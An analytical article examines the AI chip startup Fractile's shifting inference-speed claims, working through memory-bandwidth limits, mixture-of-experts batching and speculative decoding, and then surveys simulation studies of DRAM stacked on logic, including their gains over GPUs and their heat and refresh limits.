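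Operators already charge a lot for speed. The software developer Simon Willison noted in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $37.50 per million output tokens for prompts above 200,000 tokens, and $225, six times as much, in fast mode. Anthropic may simply be charging what customers will pay, so the premium may not reflect its costs. Still, it fits Goodwin's argument in Lisbon that Nvidia can get more bandwidth by linking many chips, but that the resulting systems are expensive and limited in total output. His case against GPUs is as much about the price of fast output as about whether they can produce it. Tech.eu's *UK AI chip startup Fractile raises $220M* (2026) quotes him calling inference both the "revenue engine" of the AI industry and the limit on its growth.

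### From 100 times faster to 10

In its first published claim, in July 2024, Fractile said its system would run models 100 times faster and 10 times cheaper than existing hardware. The company called these figures "initial targets". Goodwin told Kahn that they came from computer simulations and that Fractile had not yet made a test chip.

XPU.pub reported that the comparison was with Nvidia's H100, a 2022 GPU, and complained that Fractile had disclosed no supporting details. Some details came out later. According to TechRadar's *Intel's former CEO puts money into a little-known hardware startup*, the original baseline was a cluster of H100s running Llama 2 70B with eight-bit parameters and Nvidia's serving software, TensorRT-LLM.

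The factor of 100 could come from avoiding the movement of a model's parameters onto the chip, which takes "a few hundred times longer" than the calculations that use them, according to a company description on the jobs site of 8VC, another investor. A chip that never had to move them could in principle save nearly all of that time. But the ratio is for a single request, and batching removes most of the waste. TechRadar doesn't give the batch size of the H100 cluster, so it's unclear how much of the hundredfold gain would remain against a GPU system operated in the usual way.

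In early 2025 Fractile gave TechRadar a newer projection, this time against Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the generation after the H100. Fractile expected 50 times as many tokens per second per user and more than 10 times the total output per megawatt. This is its most precise claim, because the company named both the rival system and the quantities compared.

The next figure was 25 times faster at a tenth of the cost. Converge Digest attributes it to Fractile's public materials and gives the baseline as "existing hardware". The Next Web found it in recent investor materials in May 2026, but also printed the older claim, which still appears on 8VC's jobs site as a gain of "two orders of magnitude". That entry is probably out of date, since it also lists Fractile as a seed-stage company with at most 50 employees.

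Stanciuc reports that in November 2026 Goodwin claimed the stacked design could make inference up to 10 times faster. The company's post that month, as quoted by Evertiq, gave no multiple. The Cabinet Office announcement describes the hardware as faster, more energy efficient and less costly, but gives no figures.

| Date | Claim | Compared with | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 100× faster, 10× cheaper | Nvidia GPUs (H100 cluster, Llama 2 70B) | Simulation, before any test chip | Fractile; Goodwin to Kahn; baseline from TechRadar |
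| July 2024 | 20× the operations per watt | Any system Fractile knew of | Design target | Fractile |
| Early 2025 | 50× the tokens per second per user, over 10× the output per megawatt | Nvidia Blackwell systems | Projection | Fractile to TechRadar |
| By May 2026 | Up to 25× faster, a tenth of the cost | "Existing hardware" | Not stated | Fractile's materials, in Converge Digest and The Next Web |
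| May 2026 | 1,200 tokens per second, or 30× faster | About 40 on "existing chips" | Target | Goodwin's blog post, in BusinessCloud |
| November 2026 | Up to 10× faster | Not stated | Not stated; no production chip | Goodwin, as Stanciuc reports |

Fractile's claims use several different measures. Only the 2025 projection and the 1,200 target define speed, as the rate at which one user receives tokens. "Cheaper" could refer to the cost of each token or to the price of the hardware. A larger batch lowers the cost per token but slows each user's output, so a system might be 25 times faster with a small batch and 10 times cheaper with a large one, but never both at once. Of the two energy claims, operations per watt describes the arithmetic circuits, while output per megawatt covers the whole system.

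The multiple halved between 2024 and 2025 at least partly because Fractile changed its baseline from the H100 to the faster Blackwell systems. The company was still working on the SRAM design at the time. The choice of baseline could also account for the later figures of "25 times" and "10 times". A single chip that delivered 1,200 tokens per second would be 30 times faster than Goodwin's 40, 23 times faster than Claude Opus 5 and 9 times faster than Opus 5's fast mode.

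Fractile's move from SRAM to DRAM may also have contributed, since it would be expected to reduce the chip's speed somewhat. That might explain the drop from 50 to 25, but it explains the drop from 25 to 10 only if the 25 still referred to the SRAM chip. Goodwin had already ruled out on-chip SRAM when The Next Web reported the 25, though that figure may have come from older materials.

Fractile may also have lowered its expectations, as chip companies often do when simulations become more detailed. If Goodwin's November figure still refers to 40 tokens per second, the chip would reach 400, and the 100 million tokens would take almost three days instead of one. Fractile has not explained the change, and the published claims are too vague to show which explanation is right.

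The target of 1,200 tokens per second is easier to check than any of the multiples, because it doesn't depend on a rival's hardware. Goodwin tied it to "large models at very long contexts", but the quoted passages give no model size, context length or number of simultaneous users. Any of these could change the required memory bandwidth by a factor of ten or more.

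## What the claimed speed would require

Fractile has not published a specification showing how its chip would reach 1,200 tokens per second. But the hardware needed for that speed depends mostly on the model's size, which developers have published for several open models. Independent estimates based on those sizes suggest that one standard server of eight Nvidia GPUs has enough memory bandwidth to reach the target for a single user. Reaching it for many users at once, with long contexts and at a reasonable price, is much harder.

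### The bandwidth limit for one user

Because each decode step reads the active parameters and the KV cache, memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on the speed for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache in bytes)

DeepSeek-V3 makes a good test case because it is large and its developers have described it in detail. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, 1,200 tokens per second would require

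37 GB × 1,200 per second ≈ 44 TB per second,

before counting the KV cache.

DeepSeek-V3's cache is unusually small because the model compresses the keys and values of all its attention heads into one short list. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 70 KB per token of context, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model. At 128,000 tokens, the longest context DeepSeek-V3 supports, the cache is 9 GB and raises the required bandwidth to 55 TB per second. The table also includes a hypothetical model of the same design with a million-token context. All the table's figures assume 16-bit caches and, except where noted, 8-bit parameters.

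| Model and context | Parameters read per token | KV cache read per token | Bandwidth for 1,200 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, very short context | 37 GB | close to 0 | 44 TB/s |
| DeepSeek-V3, 128,000 tokens | 37 GB | 9 GB | 55 TB/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 with 4-bit parameters, 128,000 tokens | 18.5 GB | 9 GB | 33 TB/s |
| Same design as DeepSeek-V3, 1 million tokens | 37 GB | 70 GB | 129 TB/s |
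| Llama 3.1 405B, 128,000 tokens | 405 GB | 66 GB | 565 TB/s |

The requirement varies 17-fold across these cases, so running "large models at very long contexts" could require very different chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the number of active parameters in their leading models. A model with five times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would need five times the bandwidth to read them. Some newer models use sparse attention, which reads only the cache entries most relevant to the new token, so they would need less bandwidth at long contexts than the table suggests.

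### How much bandwidth GPUs have

*SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists memory bandwidths of 3.35 TB per second for Nvidia's H100 and 8 TB per second for the newer B200. At the rate Ma and Patterson give, eight HBM4 stacks would provide a Rubin GPU with about 16 TB per second. None of these GPUs could run DeepSeek-V3 at 1,200 tokens per second on its own. Even if the whole model fitted on one GPU, a B200 could generate at most 216 tokens per second, and a Rubin about 440.

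Operators can combine the bandwidth of several GPUs by splitting each layer's parameters among them, so that all the GPUs read at once. This is called tensor parallelism. Operators can also give each GPU different layers, but that doesn't speed up a single user's output, because each token has to pass through the GPUs one after another.

A server with eight B200s has a combined bandwidth of 64 TB per second (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026, *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs*). At that bandwidth, DeepSeek-V3 can generate at most 1,730 tokens per second with a very short context and 1,390 with a context of 128,000 tokens. Nvidia's racks of 72 such GPUs have a combined bandwidth of 576 TB per second.

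Serving one DeepSeek-V3 user at Goodwin's 40 tokens per second would take about 1.5 TB per second, or 2% of the server's bandwidth. Operators use the rest to decode other users' requests in the same batch. In one configuration Shan and colleagues describe, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. At a fixed hourly cost per GPU, each token would cost about 30 times as much.

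The speed of 40 tokens per second is therefore largely a commercial choice and doesn't show what GPUs can do. Goodwin, quoted by Tech.eu, refers to "technical and economic limits on inference speed". Felicis writes that Fractile has to reach roughly 1,200 tokens per second "at scale", which suggests serving many users at that speed rather than running one fast demonstration.

### Larger batches use more experts

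Batching saves less in a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' tokens need different experts and the hardware has to read them all. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of 58 layers and picks eight per layer for every token, besides one expert that all tokens share. If each token's choice is random and independent, a batch of B requests uses on average

256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)^B)

of these experts per layer. Each expert has 44 million parameters, and another 17 billion parameters or so are in use for every token. The table gives the resulting memory traffic at one byte per parameter.

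| Requests decoded together | Experts used per layer | Parameters read per step | Parameters read per token produced | Bandwidth for 1,200 tokens per second each, very short contexts | The same with 128,000-token contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 37 GB | 37 GB | 44 TB/s | 55 TB/s |
| 8 | 57 | 163 GB | 20 GB | 196 TB/s | 282 TB/s |
| 32 | 163 | 434 GB | 14 GB | 520 TB/s | 866 TB/s |
| 64 | 222 | 585 GB | 9 GB | 702 TB/s | 1,392 TB/s |
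| 256 | 256 | 670 GB | 2.6 GB | 804 TB/s | 3,567 TB/s |

Batching eight requests instead of one multiplies the parameter traffic by 4.4, so each token needs a little over half as much reading as before, compared with an eighth in a conventional model. The savings become large only once the batch uses most of the experts. By the formula, a batch of 32 requests uses 64% of the experts, and a batch of 64 uses 87%. *XShare* (2026), which proposes a way for requests in a batch to share experts, reports 62% and 95%.

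More bandwidth still helps at quite large batch sizes. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) finds that a layer of experts takes time roughly proportional to the number of different experts the batch uses. It estimates that a batch needs thousands of requests before arithmetic limits the speed of these layers.

DeepSeek spreads the experts across many GPUs so that each GPU has less to read from memory. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) describes a decode system of 320 GPUs. Each GPU holds one expert, and some hold copies of the busiest ones. Even there, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each expert usually processes at most 256 tokens per batch, and the bottleneck is memory access rather than arithmetic.

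DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, or 89 trillion per second for a single user at the target speed. That is about 4% of the peak that Nvidia's researchers assume for one current AI chip, so a decode chip can devote less of its area to arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues simulated decode for 64 requests on an H100 with half its computing capacity, each step took only 22% longer.

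### 833 microseconds per token

At 1,200 tokens per second, the hardware has 833 microseconds for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, which leaves about 14 microseconds per layer. In that time the chips have to read the parameters and cache, do the arithmetic and exchange results before the next layer can begin.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia researchers, calculates the time per token as the larger of the memory time and the arithmetic time, plus the time chips spend waiting for each other. It assumes three exchanges between chips per layer, or 183 per token for DeepSeek-V3. Each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16.

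Communication takes 37 microseconds per token with the faster exchanges, which hardly matters, but 275 with the slower ones, a third of the available time. That leaves the chips only 559 microseconds to read 37 GB, which raises the required bandwidth from 44 to 66 TB per second. At 4.6 microseconds per exchange, communication would take all the available time, and the chips could not reach the target with any amount of memory bandwidth.

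Adding chips therefore gives diminishing returns. In the study's estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, going from 8 chips to 128 raises the speed from 86 to 776 tokens per second, a ninefold gain from sixteen times as many chips. Chips with more memory bandwidth could reach the same speed in a smaller group, which would also exchange data faster. For a single user, link bandwidth matters less than the delay of each message because, as Ma and Patterson note, decode sends frequent small messages.

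With larger batches, link bandwidth matters too. Zhao and colleagues calculate its effect for a system with one expert per device and 32 tokens per device at a time. Each token travels to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. This comes to 6 MB per layer, which takes 121 microseconds to transfer over InfiniBand, a common data-centre network. The system handles two half-batches in turn, so a layer takes twice that, and 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits the speed to 67 tokens per second.

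For the much faster links inside an Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second, which is also Fractile's target. Zhao and colleagues call this figure purely theoretical. It assumes that computation takes no longer than communication, and they note that in practice attention often takes most of the time because contexts are long.

GPUs also lose time between operations, because they normally run a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, and each one has to be started and synchronised. Shan and colleagues tested GLM-5, an open mixture-of-experts model that reads about 42 GB per token at eight bits. Eight B200s have enough bandwidth for about 1,500 tokens per second. The best conventional software reached 136 tokens per second with eight-bit parameters and short prompts. TileRT, a program that keeps one continuous kernel running on the GPUs,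 reached 494, or 340 with longer prompts, but could serve only one request at a time.

Low use of the available bandwidth is part of the problem. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues profiled a 30-billion-parameter model on an H100 with one request in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026). The expert kernels used 45–49% of peak memory bandwidth, and the attention kernels used only 22–25%. If a Fractile system used half of its peak bandwidth, it would need a peak of about 89 TB per second for DeepSeek-V3 instead of 44. Even without better memory, the company could gain a lot by designing its chip and software to use more of the bandwidth.

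### Fitting the model into memory

Memory also has to hold all 671 billion DeepSeek-V3 parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. The table compares the number of chips needed to hold them with the number needed to reach 44 TB per second. Davies and colleagues modelled the stacked-DRAM chip and the small SRAM chip using assumed specifications, not those of actual products.

| Hardware | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Number needed to hold 671 GB | Number needed for 44 TB/s |
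|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 9 | 14 |
| Nvidia B200 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 4 | 6 |
| SRAM-only chip, modelled | 0.5 GB | 117 TB/s | about 1,300 | 1 |
| Cerebras wafer, SRAM only | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 16 | 1 |
| Stacked-DRAM chip, modelled | 36 GB | 30 TB/s | 19 | 2 |

The SRAM-only chip has ample bandwidth, but an operator would need about 1,300 of them just to hold the model's parameters, or about 650 if the parameters were 4-bit. These chips would have little room left for KV caches, and a single 128,000-token cache for DeepSeek-V3 would fill another 18 chips.

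The stacked-DRAM chip holds much more, but capacity still determines how many an operator needs to serve one user. The nineteen chips together would have 570 TB per second, nearly 13 times the requirement, so most of their bandwidth would be available for other users. A batch of 64 with 128,000-token contexts needs 1,247 GB for parameters and caches, which 35 chips could hold. Reading it all 1,200 times per second would take 47 chips, compared with 174 B200s. These figures cover only memory traffic, and the chips would also need links fast enough to keep communication within the 833 microseconds.

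### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding reduces the required bandwidth by producing several tokens for each pass through the large model. It uses the arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle while the chip waits for memory. Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the standard method:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, say three.
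2. The large model checks all three in one pass. It can do this in parallel because the draft tokens are already there, as in prefill.
3. It compares the probability it gives each draft token with the probability the draft model gave it. If its own is at least as high, it accepts the token. If it is lower, it accepts the token with a chance equal to the ratio of the two. A token with probability 0.3 in the large model and 0.5 in the draft model has a 60% chance.
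4. At the first rejection, it picks a replacement token and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token of its own.

The acceptance rule and the way the large model picks replacements ensure that the output has exactly the same probabilities as ordinary decoding. If each draft token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a draft of three yields on average

(1 − 0.8⁴) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 2.95 tokens per pass.

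In a conventional model, the check reads the parameters only once, so the speed nearly triples before accounting for drafting time. In a mixture-of-experts model, the extra tokens need extra experts, but neighbouring tokens often need the same ones. Ranjan and colleagues measured this in Kimi-K2.5, which picks eight of 384 experts per token. Four consecutive tokens used 23 different experts per layer, compared with 31 if experts were chosen at random. If DeepSeek-V3 behaved the same way, checking a draft of three tokens would read about 76 GB, or 26 GB for each token produced. The bandwidth needed for 1,200 tokens per second would fall from 44 to about 31 TB per second, and the time available per layer would rise from 14 to about 40 microseconds, less the time for drafting.

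GPUs gain even more from speculative decoding than one would expect from these numbers. For Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, a pass over four tokens should take nearly twice as long as a pass over one, based on the amount of data involved. Ranjan and colleagues found that it took only 12% longer, partly because the GPUs used their bandwidth poorly when decoding a single token. A chip that came closer to its bandwidth limit would probably gain less, so speculative decoding may narrow Fractile's advantage.

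DeepSeek uses a version of the method that predicts one extra token per pass, which made its output 1.8 times as fast, according to Zhao and colleagues. Other versions are inexact. One, by Emara and colleagues, keeps several drafts and favours the more probable ones instead of rejecting tokens. With Llama 70B on four H100s, it was 5.2 times faster than ordinary decoding, and its accuracy stayed within 3% of the original model's.

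The most direct comparison with Fractile's target is Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026). In June 2026, Xiaomi ran a trillion-parameter model at more than 1,000 tokens per second, with peaks around 1,200, on a single server with eight ordinary GPUs. It stored the experts in four bits, used TileRT, and drafted blocks of up to eight tokens. The large model confirmed an average of 6.3 tokens per pass for code, 5.6 for mathematics and 4.3 for agents. At 1,200 tokens per second and 6.3 tokens per pass, each pass can take more than five milliseconds. Drafting helps less in ordinary conversation, where the next words are harder to guess.

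Xiaomi charged three times its normal price for about ten times the speed. This was a promotional price for a two-week trial with few places, so it may not have covered the cost. Shan and colleagues report that TileRT is limited to one request per server, which suggests that the service was expensive to run.

### Which claims are possible

Fractile's target is physically possible for one user of a model like DeepSeek-V3, and Xiaomi has come close to it on GPUs with a larger model. Goodwin's November claim of up to 10 times faster is easier to meet if the baseline is still 40 tokens per second. At 400 tokens per second, DeepSeek-V3 would need only 15 TB per second of memory bandwidth, less than two B200s provide. A hundredfold increase to 4,000 tokens per second would need 148 TB per second and leave 4.1 microseconds per layer. Three exchanges of 1.5 microseconds each would not fit in that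 time, so reaching this speed would require faster links or speculative decoding. Davies and colleagues expect stacked DRAM and SRAM systems to reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second per user with 128,000-token contexts. They think 10,000 tokens per second would require changes to the models.

Their study also concluded that no hardware with HBM3, the kind of memory in GPUs up to Blackwell, could reach 1,000 tokens per second on large models with long contexts. That is too pessimistic for DeepSeek-V3. The study's speeds match those of hardware that reads nearly all 671 GB for every token, which is realistic for a large batch but not for one user.

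The cost claim is harder to judge. If memory traffic were the only constraint, fast output wouldn't have to cost more per token than slow output, because 30 times as many GPUs would produce 30 times as many tokens per second from the same batch of 256 requests. In practice, adding GPUs doesn't shorten the delays between chips and between kernels, so the GPUs spend a growing share of their time idle. Chips with several times the bandwidth of a GPU would lose less time this way, because an operator would need fewer of them to reach the same speed.

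To cut the cost per token to a tenth at the same batch size, Fractile would need about ten times the usable bandwidth per dollar that GPUs provide, counting the cost of power and links. It has not published its chip's price or bandwidth. The target of 1,200 tokens per second would be a clear advance if it applied to dozens of users at once, with contexts of 128,000 tokens or more. For a single user with a short prompt, it would roughly match what Xiaomi achieved on eight GPUs a month after Goodwin's blog post.

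## Simulation studies of DRAM stacked on logic

Fractile has given no figures for its stack of DRAM on logic, but university groups and chip companies have been simulating similar chips since 2025. In their simulations, decode runs 1.3 to 3.6 times faster with stacked DRAM than on Nvidia's H200 (an H100 with faster memory), depending mostly on the batch size. The gains over older GPUs are sometimes much larger. The studies also suggest that heat will limit a stack's bandwidth long before the room for connections does.

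### Connections across the face of the chip

HBM has to fit all its data lines along the short edge of the processor die, so each line runs fast, at up to 8 gigabits per second in HBM4. Memory stacked on the face of the die can have many more lines and run them slowly. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators*, describe a chip with 262,144 data lines at half a gigabit per second each:

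262,144 × 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 16,400 GB per second, or 16.4 TB per second.

A Rubin GPU gets the same bandwidth from its eight HBM4 stacks, using a sixteenth as many lines, each running sixteen times as fast.

Older stacking methods join dies with solder bumps, which are too large for so many lines. Hybrid bonding instead joins small copper contacts directly, without solder. The contacts are set into an insulating surface on each die. The factory polishes both surfaces flat and presses them together. The insulators stick to each other, and heating makes the copper expand and fuse. With contacts 3 micrometres apart, a square millimetre holds about 110,000, so all 262,144 data lines would fit into 2.4 square millimetres of an 800-square-millimetre die. *M3D-FLOW* (2026) gives spacings as small as 1 micrometre.

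Hybrid bonding connects only the two surfaces that touch, so a stack of several DRAM dies also needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), copper-filled holes that carry signals through a die to the next one. HBM has TSVs too, but the stacks in these studies use finer ones, which leave room for every DRAM die to have its own data lines to the logic. A newer method builds the DRAM layers one after another on the same wafer and needs no TSVs between them, but Li and colleagues note that it is not yet in mass production.

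The short connections also save energy. Li and colleagues estimate that a memory access takes 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, 77–83% less than with HBM. Serving one DeepSeek-V3 user at Fractile's target of 1,200 tokens per second would take 230 to 310 watts just to read the parameters from a stack like this, compared with almost 1,400 watts from HBM.

A cheaper form of stacking keeps standard HBM and puts the compute circuits in the bottom die of each stack. Ma and Patterson expect this to use two to three times less power than HBM but to give no more bandwidth, because the memory interface stays the same. Only a custom stack with a wider interface raises the bandwidth. Fractile describes custom DRAM with much higher bandwidth than HBM, which fits the custom kind. Ma and Patterson recommend research on both kinds but did not simulate either.

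### Layers for capacity and layers for bandwidth

*DeepStack* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two ways to add a layer of DRAM. The layer can have its own data lines to the logic or share those of another layer. Either way it adds capacity, but it adds bandwidth only if it has its own lines. Giving it those lines also takes power and requires memory controllers, which use space on the logic die that could otherwise hold compute circuits.

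The standard simulated chip has four connected DRAM layers on an 800-square-millimetre logic die, with 64 GiB of capacity and 13.1 TB per second of memory bandwidth. Ten such chips could hold the parameters of DeepSeek-V3, or five if each had nine layers of the same density.

Bandwidth does not keep rising with the number of layers. Data takes time to arrive after the chip requests it, and the chip needs buffer space for everything on its way:

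bandwidth ≤ buffer size ÷ delay.

If a read takes 100 nanoseconds, a bandwidth of 13.1 TB per second requires 1.3 MB of buffers. More layers need larger buffers, but their controllers take up space that the buffers could use. In the simulations, usable bandwidth peaked at about nine layers and was 40% lower with twelve layers than with nine. This limit applies to a 7-nanometre logic process, and a newer process could fit more buffers into the same area.

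The best number of layers also depends on the work. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3 with all layers connected.

| Phase | Batch | Best number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | Small (4 requests) | About 9 |
| Decode | Large (1,024 requests) | 6 to 7 |
| Prefill | Small | About 7 |
| Prefill | Large | 2 |

Small-batch decode needs little arithmetic, so it benefits most from giving up compute circuits for bandwidth. Mo and colleagues conclude that operators might do better with different chips for small and large batches, rather than only for prefill and decode. Compared with the fastest designs, the most energy-efficient ones had more layers but connected fewer of them, and produced 3–24% more tokens per joule.

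Nine DRAM layers may be difficult to make. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites industry partners as saying that the current mature process supports four layers, with a total capacity of at least 80 GB.

### Speed gains over GPUs

The studies differ in the chips they simulate, the GPUs they compare them with and what they measure. The table lists results for whole systems with several chips, except for the bandwidths, which are per chip.

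| Study | Stacked DRAM | GPU | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | 13.1 TB/s | H200, 4.8 TB/s; H100, 3.3 TB/s | Decode output, batch of 1 | Up to 2.79× |
| Mo and colleagues | 13.1 TB/s | The same | Decode output, batch of 1,024 | 1.30–1.48× |
| Li and colleagues (ATLAS) | 16 TB/s | H200, 4.8 TB/s | Decode speed, batches of 16 and 64 | 2.53× on average, 3.64× at most |
| He, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Tasa* | 6 to 8 TB/s | A100, 1.6 TB/s | Output including prefill | 2.85× on average |
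| Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LaMoSys3.5D* | 26.2 TB/s for decode | A100, about 2 TB/s | Time between tokens | 17× shorter on average |
| Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule* | Not stated | A100 at 400 watts | Decode output at 250 watts | 1.85× |

Mo and colleagues gave the GPUs and the stacked chips the same total logic area and scaled the GPUs from a 4-nanometre process to a 7-nanometre one. This cut the GPUs' arithmetic by a third but left their memory bandwidth unchanged. The comparison is therefore fair for small batches but probably understates GPU performance for large ones. For a single request, the gain of up to 2.79 times is close to the stacked chip's 2.7-fold bandwidth advantage over the H200. With 1,024 requests, arithmetic takes up more of the time and the gain halves. Choosing the best number of layers and the best links raised the large-batch gain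 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1.73 times. In prefill, the stacked chips were no faster than the H200.

Li, Xue and colleagues built a simulator, ATLAS, and checked it against measurements of a test chip with stacked DRAM. Its errors for memory access, arithmetic and communication were at most 8.57%. They compared eight simulated chips with eight H200s on four models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-235B, with contexts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each simulated chip has about a quarter of the H200's arithmetic speed and a peak power of 242 watts, compared with 700 for the GPU. The simulated chips used 6.7 times less energy for the same work. They were also faster, but by a smaller factor.

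Wang and colleagues, at Peking University and Alibaba, designed separate chips for the two phases of inference and placed them side by side in one package. The five prefill chips have four DRAM layers each, and the four decode chips have eight. Tokens followed each other 17 times faster than on a system of 24 A100s, but the first token took about 2.1 times as long because the package had less computing power for prefill. Total output was almost the same, at 3,466 tokens per second against 3,370. Both systems received requests at the same rates, so the similar totals may reflect the load more than either system's capacity.

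The 17-fold gain is also much larger than the difference in bandwidth explains. The four decode chips have a combined bandwidth of 105 TB per second, only about three times that of the 16 A100s that handled decode. Wang and colleagues credit the bandwidth of each chip and their way of streaming data directly from the DRAM to the arithmetic circuits. Using fewer chips probably also helped by reducing communication between them. The result therefore compares two complete systems, and little of the gain can be attributed to stacking alone.

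The clearest estimate of that effect comes from Karfakis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Belgian research institute imec. They modeled an A100 with stacked DRAM in place of its HBM and searched for the best use of the logic area under a fixed power limit. On eight GPUs running DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small mixture-of-experts model, the stacked design with a 250-watt limit decoded 1.85 times as fast as the standard A100, which could use 400 watts. With a 200-watt limit, it was 1.44 times as fast. If both chips ran at their limits, the 250-watt design would produce about three times as many tokens per joule. A newer logic process raised its speedup only to 2.06 times, so most of the speedup came from the memory.

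The best decode design had no L2 cache, the large on-chip memory that lets a GPU reuse data without reading it from HBM again. Decode reuses too little data to need one when reading from DRAM adds little overhead. Training reuses more, so the best training design kept a small L2 cache.

### Heat and refresh

A DRAM cell slowly loses its charge, so the memory has to read and rewrite every row at regular intervals, which is called refresh. A bank cannot serve other reads while it is refreshing. Cells lose charge faster when they are hot, and in a stack with the cooling on top, heat from the logic has to pass through the DRAM to get out. In their simulations, He and colleagues assume that the memory must refresh every 32 milliseconds at up to 85°C, every 16 at up to 95°C and every 8 at up to 105°C.

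The loss of bandwidth from refresh is modest. Wang and colleagues calculate that heating their chips from 65 to 105°C would cut usable bandwidth by about 10% and increase the logic's leakage power by about 20%, which produces more heat. Keeping the chip cool reduces performance more, because most of these studies set a limit of 85°C and their designs give up arithmetic speed or bandwidth to stay below it.

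The number of layers matters less for temperature than the power does. For a tile 10 millimetres square, Mo and colleagues estimate

temperature rise in °C = power in watts × (0.56 + 0.01 × number of layers).

At 100 watts, a four-layer tile gets 60°C warmer than its surroundings, and a nine-layer tile gets 65°C warmer. Removing five layers from the nine-layer tile would therefore cool it about as much as reducing its power by 8%.

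Stacking also makes hot spots worse. He and colleagues simulated a chip with 48 cores and four DRAM layers running a 66-billion-parameter model. The hottest part of the logic reached about 89°C and the DRAM 82 to 86°C. (The paper prints 361.79°C for the logic, which must be kelvin.) Heat collects in the middle of the die, so the hot spots differed by up to 11.1°C, compared with 2.5°C on a flat chip with the same power. Going from 24 to 72 cores raised the peak temperature by 23°C in the stack and 15°C on the flat chip.

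The ATLAS simulations show that memory bandwidth adds heat. The chosen design has 16 cores, each with 16 memory channels, and each channel delivers 64 GB per second. Li and colleagues also tried two and four times as many channels, with a liquid-cooled copper plate on the chip.

| Channels per core | Total bandwidth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 TB/s | Best average speed |
| 32 | 33 TB/s | 84.9°C after a 30% cut in arithmetic speed |
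| 64 | 66 TB/s | 110.2°C even at a tenth of the normal clock speed |

Doubling the bandwidth to 33 TB per second is possible, but the chip loses arithmetic throughput that conventional models need at these batch sizes. For mixture-of-experts models, the benefit of the extra bandwidth outweighs the loss, especially in the smaller batch, where each expert handles only a few tokens. At 66 TB per second, the DRAM and its controllers produce so much heat that slowing the compute circuits no longer helps.

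The simplest way to reduce the heat is to lower the clock speed and voltage of the logic. Ma and Patterson suggest this because decode needs little arithmetic. Mo and colleagues assume that power rises with the cube of the clock speed, so halving the power used for switching would reduce the speed by only about a fifth. Prefill and large-batch decode would slow down more, because arithmetic limits them.

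Other remedies rearrange the logic. In He and colleagues' simulation, moving the cores apart by half their width and height lowered the peak temperature by 10°C but made the chip 2.25 times as large. They preferred to replace some of the cores with more efficient ones designed for attention, and to place several of those in the hot centre. This lowered the peak by 4 to 6°C on average, which let the chip run at a higher clock speed, and it was 1.33 times as fast as a stacked chip with identical cores. The mixed chip was slower than the uniform one unless the efficient cores borrowed memory bandwidth from their neighbours.

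Larger on-chip buffers also reduce heat, because the chip reads from DRAM less often. Mo and colleagues found designs below 85°C with high output for every workload they tested, though many of the fastest candidates for large-batch decode were too hot. All the acceptable designs used less than 0.8 watts per square millimetre. They note that liquid cooling already removes at least 1.34 watts per square millimetre from Nvidia's Rubin GPU. That leaves some room for hotter stacks, but a GPU's logic can safely run at temperatures where stacked DRAM would need constant refreshing.

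### How well the results fit Fractile's target

Much of the variation in the gains comes from which GPU each study used for comparison. The A100 dates from 2020, and Fractile's first customers will compare its chip with Blackwell and Rubin. The ATLAS chip has more than three times the bandwidth of an H200, but only twice that of a B200 and no more than that of a Rubin. Wang and colleagues' decode chip has 3.3 times the bandwidth of a B200 and 1.6 times that of a Rubin. A Rubin GPU has two large compute dies, so the stacked chips would do about twice as well if compared by logic area. If small-batch speed follows bandwidth, as it did in Mo and colleagues' results, these chips would be roughly two to three times as fast as a B200 and at most 1.6 times as fast as a Rubin.

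A chip would need 80 TB per second of memory bandwidth to be ten times as fast as a B200 through bandwidth alone, which is more than the ATLAS design that overheated had. Fractile could have better DRAM, a newer logic process or stronger cooling, and each would raise the limit.

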